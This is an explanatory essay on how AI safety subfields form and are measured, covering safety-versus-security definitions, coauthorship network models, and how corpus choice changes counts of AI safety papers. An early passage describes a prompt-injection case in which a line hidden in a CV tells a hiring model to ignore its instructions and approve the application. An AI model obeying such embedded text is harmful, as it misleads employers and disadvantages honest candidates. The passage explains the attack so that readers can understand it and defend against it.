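# How interdisciplinary subfields of AI safety form and where their expertise concentrates

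## What a research subfield is and what its records show

A research subfield is a group of researchers with shared problems and methods who work with and cite one another. Sociologists of science also call such a group a specialty or an invisible college, and they often estimate its core at about a hundred people. Many subfields form where two older disciplines meet, around a problem that neither discipline's training is enough to solve. AI safety, meaning research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, has several such meeting points, including one between computer security and machine learning.

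Suppose a company uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and each CV follows the company's instructions in the same block of text. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, the model may well do so. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, used this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to explain why experienced security people are wrong to equate this attack, called prompt injection, with SQL injection. SQL injection is an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries properly fix this by keeping commands and data apart, so the database cannot run what the visitor typed. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next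 token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the instructions and the CV. David C thinks developers may never fix the vulnerability completely.

Someone who understands attackers but not models is therefore likely to look for a fix that does not exist, and a person trained only in building models may never consider who wrote the CV. Practitioners' awareness of machine-learning security is generally low, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) attributes this partly to how little universities teach it.

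The evidence on working professionals is thin, though it points the same way. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 of them. Concern about attacks on learning systems was significantly associated with a security background (p = 0.017 and 0.035 on two measures of background) but not with a machine-learning background (p = 0.101 and 0.056). The gap between 0.035 and 0.056 is weak evidence in a sample of twelve, ten of whom had worked with machine learning. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is more informative. It reports interviews with 21 data scientists and data engineers, several of whom believed that machine learning and security were completely separate fields. Almost none had tested a model against attack before release, and poor communication between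 machine-learning and security teams hindered defences.

### Four overlapping fields

A typical problem in AI safety is how to make sure people can still switch off a system that has learned a goal its designers did not intend. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems. A typical problem is a diagnostic tool that works worse for some groups of patients than for others. AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their infrastructure from attackers, for instance stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

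Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, is the research core of AI security. Its usual example is a stop sign that someone has altered so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses that example and excludes from the field models that are inaccurate without being attacked.

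The boundary between safety and security is the hardest to draw. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw it by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. They borrow an analogy from computer networks, where random noise and an attacker can both alter a message in ways that look alike to the receiver. To guard against noise, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect the damage. An attacker can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, so guarding against deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

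In the hiring example, marking down a good candidate because of an odd page layout is a safety problem by this test, and the hidden line is a security problem. The distinction matters for studying subfields because the tools for each require different training. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) argues that the two goals often need different expertise. Security alone covers more than most people learn in one career. *Building Trust* (2024) lists adversarial machine learning alongside cryptography, network security, access management and the handling of software vulnerabilities.

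Researchers do not consistently follow this distinction, however. Lin and colleagues themselves classify bias as a safety topic, although most people who study it would say they work in AI ethics. They also note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety issue. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, call AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and include defence against deliberate attacks in it. That choice alone can change a count by thousands of papers.

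The scope of "AI security" has also shifted. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that began with fooling classifiers and now also covers protecting model weights, using AI for cyber defence, and containing AI agents that might attack the infrastructure they run on. Lin and colleagues' definitions, which depend on intent, are hard to apply to such agents, because no human may have intended the harm, yet the defender has to plan as if against an enemy. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a standard taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective things the field could do.

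### Signs that a subfield exists

A topic can be defined without a subfield having formed around it. Three signs of a subfield are that people work on the same problem, that they form a connected group, and that institutions such as conferences, paid posts and grants keep the work going when individuals leave. These signs can appear years apart.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work on adversarial machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a spam filter. A workshop followed in 2007 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 a different set of researchers found that imperceptible changes to a picture could fool deep neural networks, and Biggio and Roli say that much of the later work rediscovered what the earlier group already knew. For a while, at least two groups were working on the same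 problem. Biggio and Roli belonged to the earlier group and had a stake in the claim that it came first, but the dates of the papers and workshops support that claim.

Paid jobs came later still. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an interview study that shares its main title with the NIST taxonomy, covered 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning.

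Institutions can also exist without a joint group. Red teams are testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, and both AI companies and ordinary security departments have them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites an earlier systematic review that found that the two kinds of team work mostly independently, with their own researchers and conferences, although employers now ask both to test AI systems.

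AI safety shows the reverse pattern. According to Lin and colleagues, its central problems drew attention from the mid-2000s. Yet *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, whereas AI ethics has had two, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. Much of the newest work in AI safety comes out as preprints and blog posts. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, found no authoritative journal of AI safety and no single category for it in the main research repositories. Having a dedicated conference is therefore a poor test of whether a subfield exists, since AI safety plainly exists and would fail it.

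### Five kinds of record

The science of science, the quantitative study of how research is organised, has to infer all this from records that researchers produce for other reasons. Most studies begin by choosing a corpus, the set of papers to examine. Petrovich warns in *Science mapping*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, that there is no purely objective way to choose one. The same article can belong to one field by its authors' department and to another by its journal.

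**Citations** show which earlier work a paper acknowledges building on. Algorithms can group papers that cite one another heavily into clusters, and a cluster is a fair first guess at a subfield. But citations miss parallel work, where papers address the same problem without citing one another. Toner and Acharya used such clusters to trace research on robustness, most of it about adversarial inputs, and found almost no papers from before 2014. Biggio and Roli date the start of this work ten years earlier. The most likely explanation is that the newer papers seldom cited the older ones on spam filters, so the algorithm put the older work in other clusters. Clusters can also change. A major update in August 2021 regrouped the papers, and the clusters that Toner and Acharya had described no longer existed in their original form when their brief came out.

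The **acknowledgements** at the end of a paper name funders and people who helped informally. Lin and colleagues thank seven people, not listed as authors, for discussions and feedback. They also report that two grants from the US National Science Foundation and an award from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences "partially supported" the research, but don't give the amounts. The acknowledgements show who helped fund the work, but not whether it would have happened without that funding.

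**Affiliations**, the employers printed under the authors' names, let a study assign papers to companies, universities and countries. But they show where someone worked at only one time, and people change jobs. One author of *AI Security Priorities* is listed under Watertight AI, a start-up, with a footnote explaining that the work was done while the author was at the research institute RAND. Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, so a count by sector has to divide her between the two, count her twice or choose one. Employers change too. Within two weeks of approving *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST had to upload a version with corrected affiliations because companies had bought one another and institutions had changed their names.

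**Job data** covers vacancies, staff lists and surveys of employers, and it is the most direct evidence that employers will pay for a skill. The six organisations out of 28 that were ready to assign staff are rough job data, though being ready to assign staff is not the same as hiring. Job data misses work that isn't in anyone's job title. Among the companies in the interviews by Mink and colleagues, responsibility for defending models was often unclear. A search by job title would miss the people who did some of this work on the side, and it wouldn't show where nobody did it.

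### Coauthorship and a network of six authors

The fifth record is **coauthorship**, which shows who has worked together closely enough to sign the same paper. A coauthorship network is a graph whose points are authors, with a link between any two who have written a paper together. In a small invented example, six authors write four papers. Ana and Ben come from computer security, Dev and Emma come from machine learning, and Chloe and Farid have some training in both.

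| Paper | Authors | New links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana–Ben, Ana–Chloe, Ben–Chloe |
| 2 | Chloe, Dev, Emma | Chloe–Dev, Chloe–Emma, Dev–Emma |
| 3 | Ana, Ben | none (the pair already has a link) |
| 4 | Farid | none |

The network has six links. A component is a set of authors who can all reach one another along links. This network has two components, one containing only Farid and the other containing the remaining five authors. In a real field, small components tend to merge as people collaborate, and the one that comes to hold most of the authors is called the giant component.

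Ana and Emma have never written together, but Ana has written with Chloe and Chloe with Emma. That route, two links long, is the shortest path between them. Chloe sits on it, and also on the shortest paths from Ana to Dev, from Ben to Dev and from Ben to Emma. A person who lies on many of the shortest paths between others is a broker, and the usual measure is betweenness centrality. For an author *v*,

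B(*v*) = Σ σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) / σ(*s*, *t*),

where the sum runs over all pairs of other authors *s* and *t* that some path connects, σ(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest paths between them, and σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. Each of Chloe's four pairs has exactly one shortest path and she is on it, so B(Chloe) = 4. Everyone else scores 0. Since the five other authors make ten pairs, some studies would divide and report 0.4. Take Chloe away and the security pair loses all contact with the machine-learning pair.

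Such a number is somewhat suspect because co-authorship links measure collaboration unevenly. *AI Security Priorities* has 12 authors, so it alone creates 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 links. But individual experts drafted separate parts and the lead authors combined them, so many of those pairs may hardly have worked together. Experts who gave interviews or scored the priorities without being listed as authors get no links from the paper. Similarly, Farid could talk to Chloe every week and still count as isolated.

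Misidentified authors cause a cruder error. Petrovich describes the work of separating authors who share a name and merging different names for the same author. If a database spells Chloe's name differently on papers 1 and 2, it will hold seven authors in three components, every betweenness score will be 0, and the two disciplines will appear unconnected. If the papers are by two different Chloes and the database merges them, it will show a broker who does not exist.

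## How scattered authors become a connected field

In the invented network of six authors, a single paper by Chloe, Dev and Emma connected the machine-learning researchers to the security researchers. Several studies have examined at what point such mergers produce a giant component in a real field, and whether this happens the same way in every field.

### The random-graph threshold

In the simplest model, authors are points and links form between them at random. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi began studying such networks in 1959. *Scale-Free Identity* (Lietz, 2016) summarises their main finding, that a giant component forms once the average number of links per point, called the average degree, exceeds 1.

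To see why, start from one author and follow her links to her coauthors, then their links to people not yet reached, and so on. If each new person leads on average to fewer than one further new person, the search soon runs out. If each leads to more than one, it can keep growing until it covers a sizeable share of the network. The same reasoning gives the size of that share, S. An author is outside the giant component only if none of her coauthors is in it, and in a large random network with average degree k this means

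S = 1 − e^(−kS).

Below k = 1, the only solution is S = 0, which means there is no giant component. The giant component contains about 58% of authors at k = 1.5 and about 80% at k = 2.

Researchers do not choose coauthors at random, however. If 300 people wrote 100 papers, with three authors on each paper and nobody on two papers, every author would have a degree of 2. A random network with the same average degree would have about 80% of its members in one component, but the largest component here would have three people. A paper links all its authors to one another, so many of the links in a real field connect people who already share a coauthor.

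Later links also tend to be local. *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (Lee, Goh and colleagues, 2010) followed one field month by month and found that about 47% of new links between existing authors joined two people who already shared a coauthor, compared with the 1.5% expected from random linking. A real field should therefore need an average degree some way above 1 before it connects, and how far above will depend on how its members work.

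### Links that grow faster than authors

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, measured this in nine fields over periods of about twenty to forty-five years. Plotted against calendar time, the fields grew in quite different ways. Plotted against the number of authors N, the number of links E followed the same kind of curve in all of them:

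E = c × N^a,

where c and a are constants that differ from field to field. At this point in their text Bettencourt and Kaiser call E the number of links "per node", meaning per author. Their next formula works only if E is the total number of links in the network, which is also how they use it in their graphs. Each link adds one to the degree of two authors, so

average degree = 2E / N = 2c × N^(a − 1).

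If a is 1, the average degree stays at 2c however many people join. If a is above 1, authors have more coauthors on average as the field grows. This is called densification, and it can move a field past a threshold it started below. With a = 1.22, when the number of authors grows tenfold, the number of links grows about 17-fold and the average degree rises by two thirds.

In an earlier study, Bettencourt, Kaiser and a colleague found that a was above 1 in virtually every field they examined, mostly between 1.05 and 1.38. The exception was cold fusion, the attempt to produce nuclear fusion at around room temperature, where a was consistent with 1. People kept joining, but the field did not become more tightly connected. One failed field is too little evidence to conclude that densification separates real discoveries from false ones.

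For example, quantum computing has constants c = 0.38 and a = 1.22, and its giant component emerged when the field had 171 authors. The formula gives 0.38 × 171^1.22, or about 201 links, and an average degree of 2 × 0.38 × 171^0.22 ≈ 2.36. Bettencourt and Kaiser measured an average degree of 2.85 at that point, which corresponds to about 244 links. The table gives their figures for all nine fields, ordered by each field's size when it connected.

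| Field | Authors in the data | a | Authors at the transition | Degree predicted | Degree measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 66,629 | 1.05 | 18 | 7.44 | 3.67 |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | 61 | 5.01 | 2.03 |
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | 114 | 1.09 | 1.65 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 4,190 | 1.17 | 157 | 4.39 | 4.01 |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.22 | 171 | 2.36 | 2.85 |
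| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | 228 | 1.75 | 2.16 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | 915 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1.36 | 1,460 | 1.93 | 3.72 |
| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.18 | 3.05 |

Every measured degree is above the random-graph threshold of 1, which is consistent with the argument about triangles. The critical sizes vary widely, and may depend more on the breadth of the problem than on the number of disciplines involved, though nine fields are too few to settle this. String theory, which lies within one discipline, connected at 915 authors, while sustainability science, which draws people from many specialties, connected only at 6,285. Research on scrapie and prions also involved authors with varied expertise, but they worked on one narrow problem and connected at 61.

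Bettencourt and Kaiser make a larger claim as well. In physics, water and carbon dioxide boil at different temperatures but approach their boiling points in the same mathematical way. They argue that fields likewise connect at different sizes but in the same way. For a field with critical size N*, they measure the distance from the transition as

τ = (N / N*)^(a − 1) − 1,

and predict that near the transition the share of authors in the largest component changes as a power of τ, with the same exponent in every field. Their best estimate of that exponent is 0.50, give or take 0.03. Together with their other estimates, it implies that a field on the point of connecting is shaped roughly like a chain, in which tight teams hang together through a few people who have written with the next team along. Losing one such person could cut the chain in two.

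The evidence for this common pattern is suggestive at best. The two main fits across the nine fields have R² values of 0.69 and 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and Bettencourt and Kaiser say that most fields show only "limited and noisy scaling" near the transition. The predicted degrees are also often inaccurate. For scrapie the formula gives 5.01 against a measured 2.03, and for H5N1 influenza 7.44 against 3.67. The prediction is too high in five of the nine fields, including these two, which does not fit Bettencourt and Kaiser's explanation that the formula tends to underestimate the number of links in small networks.

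### Three stages of growth

Bettencourt and Kaiser describe the moment of transition but say little about the individual papers that cause it. Lee and colleagues provide that detail for one field, the study of complex networks such as the web. They collected every paper published between June 1998 and December 2008 that cited any of five early works, a total of 5,008 papers by 6,816 authors, and rebuilt the coauthorship network for each month.

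The field grew in three stages. In the first, small components appeared independently, and most of the people who later had the most coauthors were already present. The second stage began around the time of the first international conference on the subject, in Kiel in July 2001. A giant component formed and spread like a tree, with many branches but few links between them. In the third stage, from about 2006, links formed between distant branches. The average distance between two authors in the giant component, which had fluctuated during the second stage, settled at about seven links.

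Single papers caused some of the largest changes. Late in 2003, a paper with four authors merged a large separate component into the giant component, and the average distance jumped because the tree now had a long new branch. A few months later, two papers linked distant branches, and the distance fell sharply. Everyone who wrote those two papers belonged to COSIN, a multinational European research project. Only 2.8% of all links in the study merged components, and another 4.7% were new links between people already in the same component. Most of the rest repeated old collaborations, attached newcomers to existing groups, or started new groups.

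Lee and colleagues then built a simulation to check whether local collaboration explains the tree stage. At each step, the model either adds a separate group of three or attaches a newcomer to an existing group. It also adds links between existing authors, usually between people who share a coauthor and occasionally between people far apart in the network. With rates taken from the real data, the simulated network grew first as a tree and later as a web. When they made distant links common, the network tangled immediately, without a tree stage. A preference for nearby coauthors is therefore enough to produce the three stages, though other mechanisms might produce them too.

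Lee and colleagues also tested whether the giant component was only an accumulation of old links. Two people who wrote together once in 1999 still count as linked in 2008, even if they never did so again. So the researchers deleted every link that a pair had not renewed within two years. By the end of 2008, 86% of the links formed up to 2006 were gone. A connected core of between 10% and 20% of all authors still survived, but its members changed quickly. Of the 1,195 people in it at the end of 2008, only 272 had been there two years earlier.

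In two older physics topics, fractal surface growth and self-organised criticality, the largest group by contrast held less than 1% of authors after the same deletion. Newcomers still arrived and researchers still published at a steady rate, so a count of papers would not have shown the decline.

### Fields that stay in pieces

Bettencourt and Kaiser chose their nine fields by hand, and all nine became established. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tried to avoid this manual selection. They sorted more than 189,000 condensed-matter physics articles, posted to a preprint server between 1992 and 2015, into 50 topics. To do this, they used a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. They gave it only titles and abstracts, with no information about authors. They then built a coauthorship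 network for each topic.

In 22 topics the network went through all three stages and ended as a dense giant component. In another 17 it stopped at the tree stage. Citron and Way report in the text that 9 topics formed no giant component, but their appendix lists 11, which brings the total to 50. At least four of the 11 are not real fields. Three contain so few papers that Citron and Way suspect the algorithm grouped them wrongly, and the fourth consists of review articles, which share a style of writing but no subject. Citron and Way conclude that "a large majority" of the networks became densely connected, but 22 out of 50 is less than half.

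The comparison with chance is more convincing. Citron and Way drew thousands of articles at random from the same collection, built a network from them, and repeated this 100 times. This null model shows what would appear by chance. In the examples they plotted, the random networks behaved very differently from the topic networks. So the giant components do not come merely from collecting enough physics papers, but from connections that form among people who write about the same topic.

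Whether a giant component appears also depends heavily on which papers a study includes. Citron and Way repeated the analysis with 660,000 articles from Web of Science, a commercial database, and 27 of the 50 topics behaved similarly in both datasets. Research on the mechanical properties of materials had 525 articles and no giant component on the preprint server, but 2,345 articles and a dense one in Web of Science. Research on Bose–Einstein condensates showed the reverse, with 1,020 articles and a dense giant component on the preprint server but only 105 articles and no giant component in Web of Science, apparently because Web of Science files many of those papers under a different branch of physics.

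Small samples look especially unreliable. On the preprint server, no topic with fewer than 450 articles formed a dense component. Researchers in other fields may not collaborate as physicists do, but the result is a reason for caution with small collections, such as the 200-paper network of AI safety research in a later section.

Lietz found that some fields grew denser without becoming connected. He assembled 25,760 articles on social networks, published between 1916 and 2012 by 45,583 authors, and divided them into five areas. Links grew faster than authors in all five, with an exponent *a* between 1.18 and 1.31, but the largest component came to hold more than 20% of authors only in social psychology and complexity science. No giant component formed in economic sociology, social network analysis or web science. Lietz writes that such growth inevitably produces a giant component. That may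 be true in the long run, but these three areas had not formed one even with about 6,800 to 15,300 authors each.

Of the five areas, economic sociology had the most tightly knit set of shared references, but its papers had long averaged fewer than two authors each. Customs about who signs a paper also affect how connected a field looks. Harrison White, whose group at Harvard did much to found the study of social networks, had written with only three of his twelve former students in the data, and Mark Granovetter, the best known, was not among them. In physics, the head of a group normally signs its papers, so the same teaching relationship would produce a coauthorship link. If coauthorship had been the test, much of economic sociology would not have counted as a subfield, though its members plainly read and built on the same work.

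Long author lists cause the opposite error. One paper in Lietz's data had 84 authors and so created 3,486 links, about 17 times as many as the formula gives for all of quantum computing when it connected. Lietz therefore removed papers with more than eight authors from part of his analysis, and Lee and colleagues dropped those with more than 20. Longer author lists also raise the exponent a. If the typical paper in a field goes from two authors to four, it produces six links instead of one, and the field appears to densify even if groups collaborate no more than before.

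### Using the transition as a signal

Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that policymakers could use the transition to recognize when a topic has become a full field of research. In seven of their nine fields, the transition came when the field had fewer than 5% of the authors it would eventually have in the data, early enough for a funder to act on.

A funder could not know the critical size in advance, though. It ranged from 18 to 6,285 authors, and the formula is very sensitive to small errors. For quantum computing, replacing the predicted degree of 2.36 with the measured 2.85 raises the critical size from 171 authors to about 407. The funder would have to watch whether separate groups in the network were merging into the largest one.

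The study also cannot show how often the signal is wrong, because all nine fields went on to grow and it did not count the topics that connected at a few hundred authors and then faded. The transition alone also does not show what caused it. Conferences, new money and a promising discovery could each bring in more people and more joint papers at once. The Kiel meeting came just as the network field began to connect, but the timing does not show that the meeting caused this, since a community about to connect is also more likely to organise a conference.

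Funders can also create the signal themselves. The COSIN members' papers show that one organised project can change a network's shape within a month or two. If a funder made joint papers a condition of its grants, it would soon see more links, even if the groups had not found a shared problem. The transition seems more useful for assessing a field in retrospect, preferably after removing old links, as Lee and colleagues did, than for deciding which field to support.

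### Fields as movements

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat a new field as something people organise, often against opposition, whereas the network studies assume that people want to work together. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to carry out a more or less coherent programme of change that goes against what most people in the domain expect of good work. They regard such movements as political because success would shift attention, jobs and money from some researchers to others.

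*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), an interview with Frickel, quotes four propositions about how such movements emerge and succeed. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers object to the main tendencies of their day. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as funding, posts and prestige, and to places where members can spend sustained time with possible recruits. Its success also depends on members presenting their ideas in ways that appeal to people already in the field.

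This account makes predictions that the network theory cannot. Two topics with equal numbers of authors and links should fare differently if only one has prominent supporters and paid posts. Complaints and resources should appear before the growth in links, which a study could check by dating each of them. A growing movement should also meet resistance, which Bettencourt and Kaiser's equations do not include.

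Granovetter's "The strength of weak ties" fits the proposition about presentation. According to Lietz, he submitted it in 1969 as a contribution to research on alienation, but it did not convince the reviewers. He dropped that framing, connected the argument to earlier work on networks, and published the paper in 1973. It became the most cited paper in the social sciences.

One well-chosen story is weak evidence for the theory, which itself rests on case studies. Its propositions don't specify how much "more likely" an outcome becomes, and testing them would require deciding who counts as high-status before looking at who won. Frickel tells Muehlhauser that case studies alone cannot give general knowledge. He would like to see movements compared across disciplines and over long periods, possibly using publication data and topic modelling. Citron and Way used both four years later, but they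 did not record complaints, money or recruitment, so their study did not make the comparison Frickel wanted.

### Cooperation without merging

Frickel and Gross explain how people might build a new field. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, asks how groups can work together while remaining separate. His *Trading Zone* describes physics as at least three subcultures (theorists, experimenters and instrument builders), each with its own journals, meetings and standards of proof. They meet in what he calls a trading zone, where two groups agree on how to exchange something without agreeing on what it means. A theorist and an experimenter can trade predictions for results even if the theorist is convinced that a particle exists because the rest of the theory requires it, and the experimenter sees it as one more curious hypothesis to test.

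Galison takes the idea from anthropology, along with an account of how trading partners communicate. They may begin with a jargon of a few words, develop it into a pidgin (a simplified mixed language), and sometimes end with a creole, which is a full language. Security and machine learning researchers could trade in a similar way. A list of prompts that break a model may be proof of a vulnerability to the security researcher who wrote it and extra training data to the developer who receives it.

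Galison's clearest case is in *Trading with the Enemy* (2010). Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists were both counting curves of a certain kind on a certain surface. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians 2,682,549,425, and each side found the other's methods almost incomprehensible. Then the mathematicians found and corrected an error in their computer program and got the physicists' number. At that point the two groups had only the number in common, and a coauthorship network would have shown no link between them. Their agreement led to joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes.

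Trade can also change a group that stays separate. During the Second World War, the physicist Julian Schwinger worked on radar with radio engineers, who taught him to replace a complicated component with a simpler one that gave the same output for the same input. He and the engineers stayed in their own fields, but he later used this way of calculating in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, for which he won a Nobel Prize.

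In the network theory, a field whose authors are still in separate components has not yet formed. Galison's account predicts that some groups will exchange methods and results for decades without ever merging. He argues that this separation makes science more stable, because experimenters can keep using instruments and procedures they trust when theory changes abruptly. Other trading zones become disciplines. Nanoscience began as an exchange among physicists, chemists, engineers and biologists, and in Bettencourt and Kaiser's data, nanotechnology became connected at 1,460 authors. Galison's idea is harder to refute than Bettencourt and Kaiser's because he doesn't say in advance which exchanges will become disciplines, and almost any useful contact between two groups could count as a trading zone.

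A lasting trading zone and a merger that has just begun both appear on a coauthorship graph as two large components with few or no links between them. To tell the two cases apart, a study would need other evidence, such as whether each group still trains its students separately and whether anyone has started a journal, conference or degree for both groups.

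## How the choice of papers changes the size and shape of AI safety

A researcher drawing a coauthorship graph of AI safety first has to decide which papers to include, and published counts differ by a factor of more than seventy. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" and analysed 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023 alone, roughly 2% of all AI research.

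Two counts from 2026 lie in between. The first comes from a public tracker that used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract. Of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, it classed 2,328 as AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) used a similar method on ten conferences and counted 2,182 AI safety papers.

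| Study | What counts as AI safety | Papers searched | Years | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azmi and colleagues | Anything with the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" in its title, abstract or keywords | Scopus | 1995 to June 2025 | Keyword search | 608 |
| ETO | Making systems work as intended with few side effects, including robustness, explainability and bias | English-language AI articles, including preprints | 2018–2023 | Classifier trained with staff labels and keyword rules | About 45,000 |
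| Conference tracker | Misalignment and the risks of the most capable models | 55,794 papers from three conferences | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | Language model | 2,328 |
| Silva and Oduro | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe | 69,290 papers from ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Language model, in two stages | 2,182 |

### Broad and narrow definitions

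ETO counts research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" as AI safety. This definition includes work on image classifiers that fail in fog, explaining credit scores, and removing bias from hiring tools. It leaves out most work on privacy, and public policy papers are less likely to qualify.

Silva and Oduro chose a narrower definition because AI companies use it in the frameworks that determine which risks they must act on. They put work on the reliability of ordinary models in a separate class and most work on social bias in ethics. To see how much the definition matters, they compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap!* (2026), where Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had sorted papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro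 classed 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. The two studies agreed on ethics papers 81.1% of the time.

Silva and Oduro count research on adversarial attacks as safety if the target is a large language model or an agent, but as reliability if it is a narrow vision model. A machine learning security group that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore count as part of AI safety only from 2025, even if its members and methods had hardly changed. Some of the growth Silva and Oduro measure probably comes from researchers moving to language models.

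The definition can also create a separation between fields. Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, and none of their 2,182 safety papers names such a community in its abstract. But they acknowledge that race research falls under ethics partly by construction, because their rules assign most research on social bias to that class. They therefore also coded the vocabulary each abstract used for racial harm, regardless of the paper's class. Only 3 of 254 race-focused papers described the harm in safety terms. This is better evidence of a real divide, although they coded race only in papers already classified as safety or ethics.

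### The same definition with new data

ETO's total for AI safety articles has changed with each release. *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and a later release counted 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. In 2026, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the window to 2019 to 2024. ETO's country table for AI safety lists 11,829 articles with an author at a US organisation, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

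Part of the difference between 45,000 and 56,000 comes from changes to the database. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that ETO removed Web of Science as a source, losing about 7% of its publications, and recalculated authors' affiliations. The earlier release gave a US share of 30%, or about 13,500 articles. The new US count is lower, even though the new release drops 2018 and adds 2024, when researchers published far more. This is most likely because of the corrected affiliations, which ETO warned would reduce some counts. Subtracting one release from another is therefore a poor way to measure growth. Within the earlier release, ETO found that annual output roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, growing by 312%.

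### Growth at the conferences

The conference counts are easier to compare because they cover mostly the same years.

| Year | Tracker: accepted papers | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share | Silva and Oduro: safety papers | Silva and Oduro: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 126 over 2021–2022 | 0.7% |
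| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | as above | as above |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The tracker's 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, so its paper count is too low. Safety's share of papers should be less affected, because it has been similar at all three conferences.

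In 2025 Silva and Oduro found 538 more safety papers than the tracker, but safety papers made up almost the same share of all papers in both studies. Both studies include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and their totals for those conferences are identical in 2020, 2022 and 2023 and close in the other years. Silva and Oduro add seven conferences: AAAI, which covers AI in general, three on language processing and three on ethics. These seven accepted 7,841 papers in 2025. If both studies had labelled papers from the shared conferences the same way, the 538 extra safety papers would be 6.9% of the papers from the seven added conferences, which is plausible. The wider choice of conferences can explain most of the gap.

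The close match in shares is weaker confirmation than it looks because both studies used DeepSeek models to sort papers into nearly the same four classes, based only on titles and abstracts. If these models tend to misclassify a certain kind of abstract, both counts will contain the error.

Growth multiples also depend heavily on the first year. The tracker's share rose 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but the 2019 share was based on only nine papers. If the model missed four safety papers that year, the true increase would be about 17-fold. Silva and Oduro report a 13-fold rise from 2020 to 2025, while the tracker's share rose about ninefold over the same years. The jump between 2023 and 2024 is more reliable because it appears in both series and involves hundreds of papers.

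### How papers get the wrong label

A keyword search can miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. A search for "AI safety" misses a paper on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) if the paper never uses that phrase. Keywords can also match papers that use them in another sense, since "alignment" can mean lining up two medical scans and "bias" can be a statistical term. Roytburg and Miller searched for keywords first and then had a language model check the matches. This check could remove false matches but could not recover papers that the keywords had missed.

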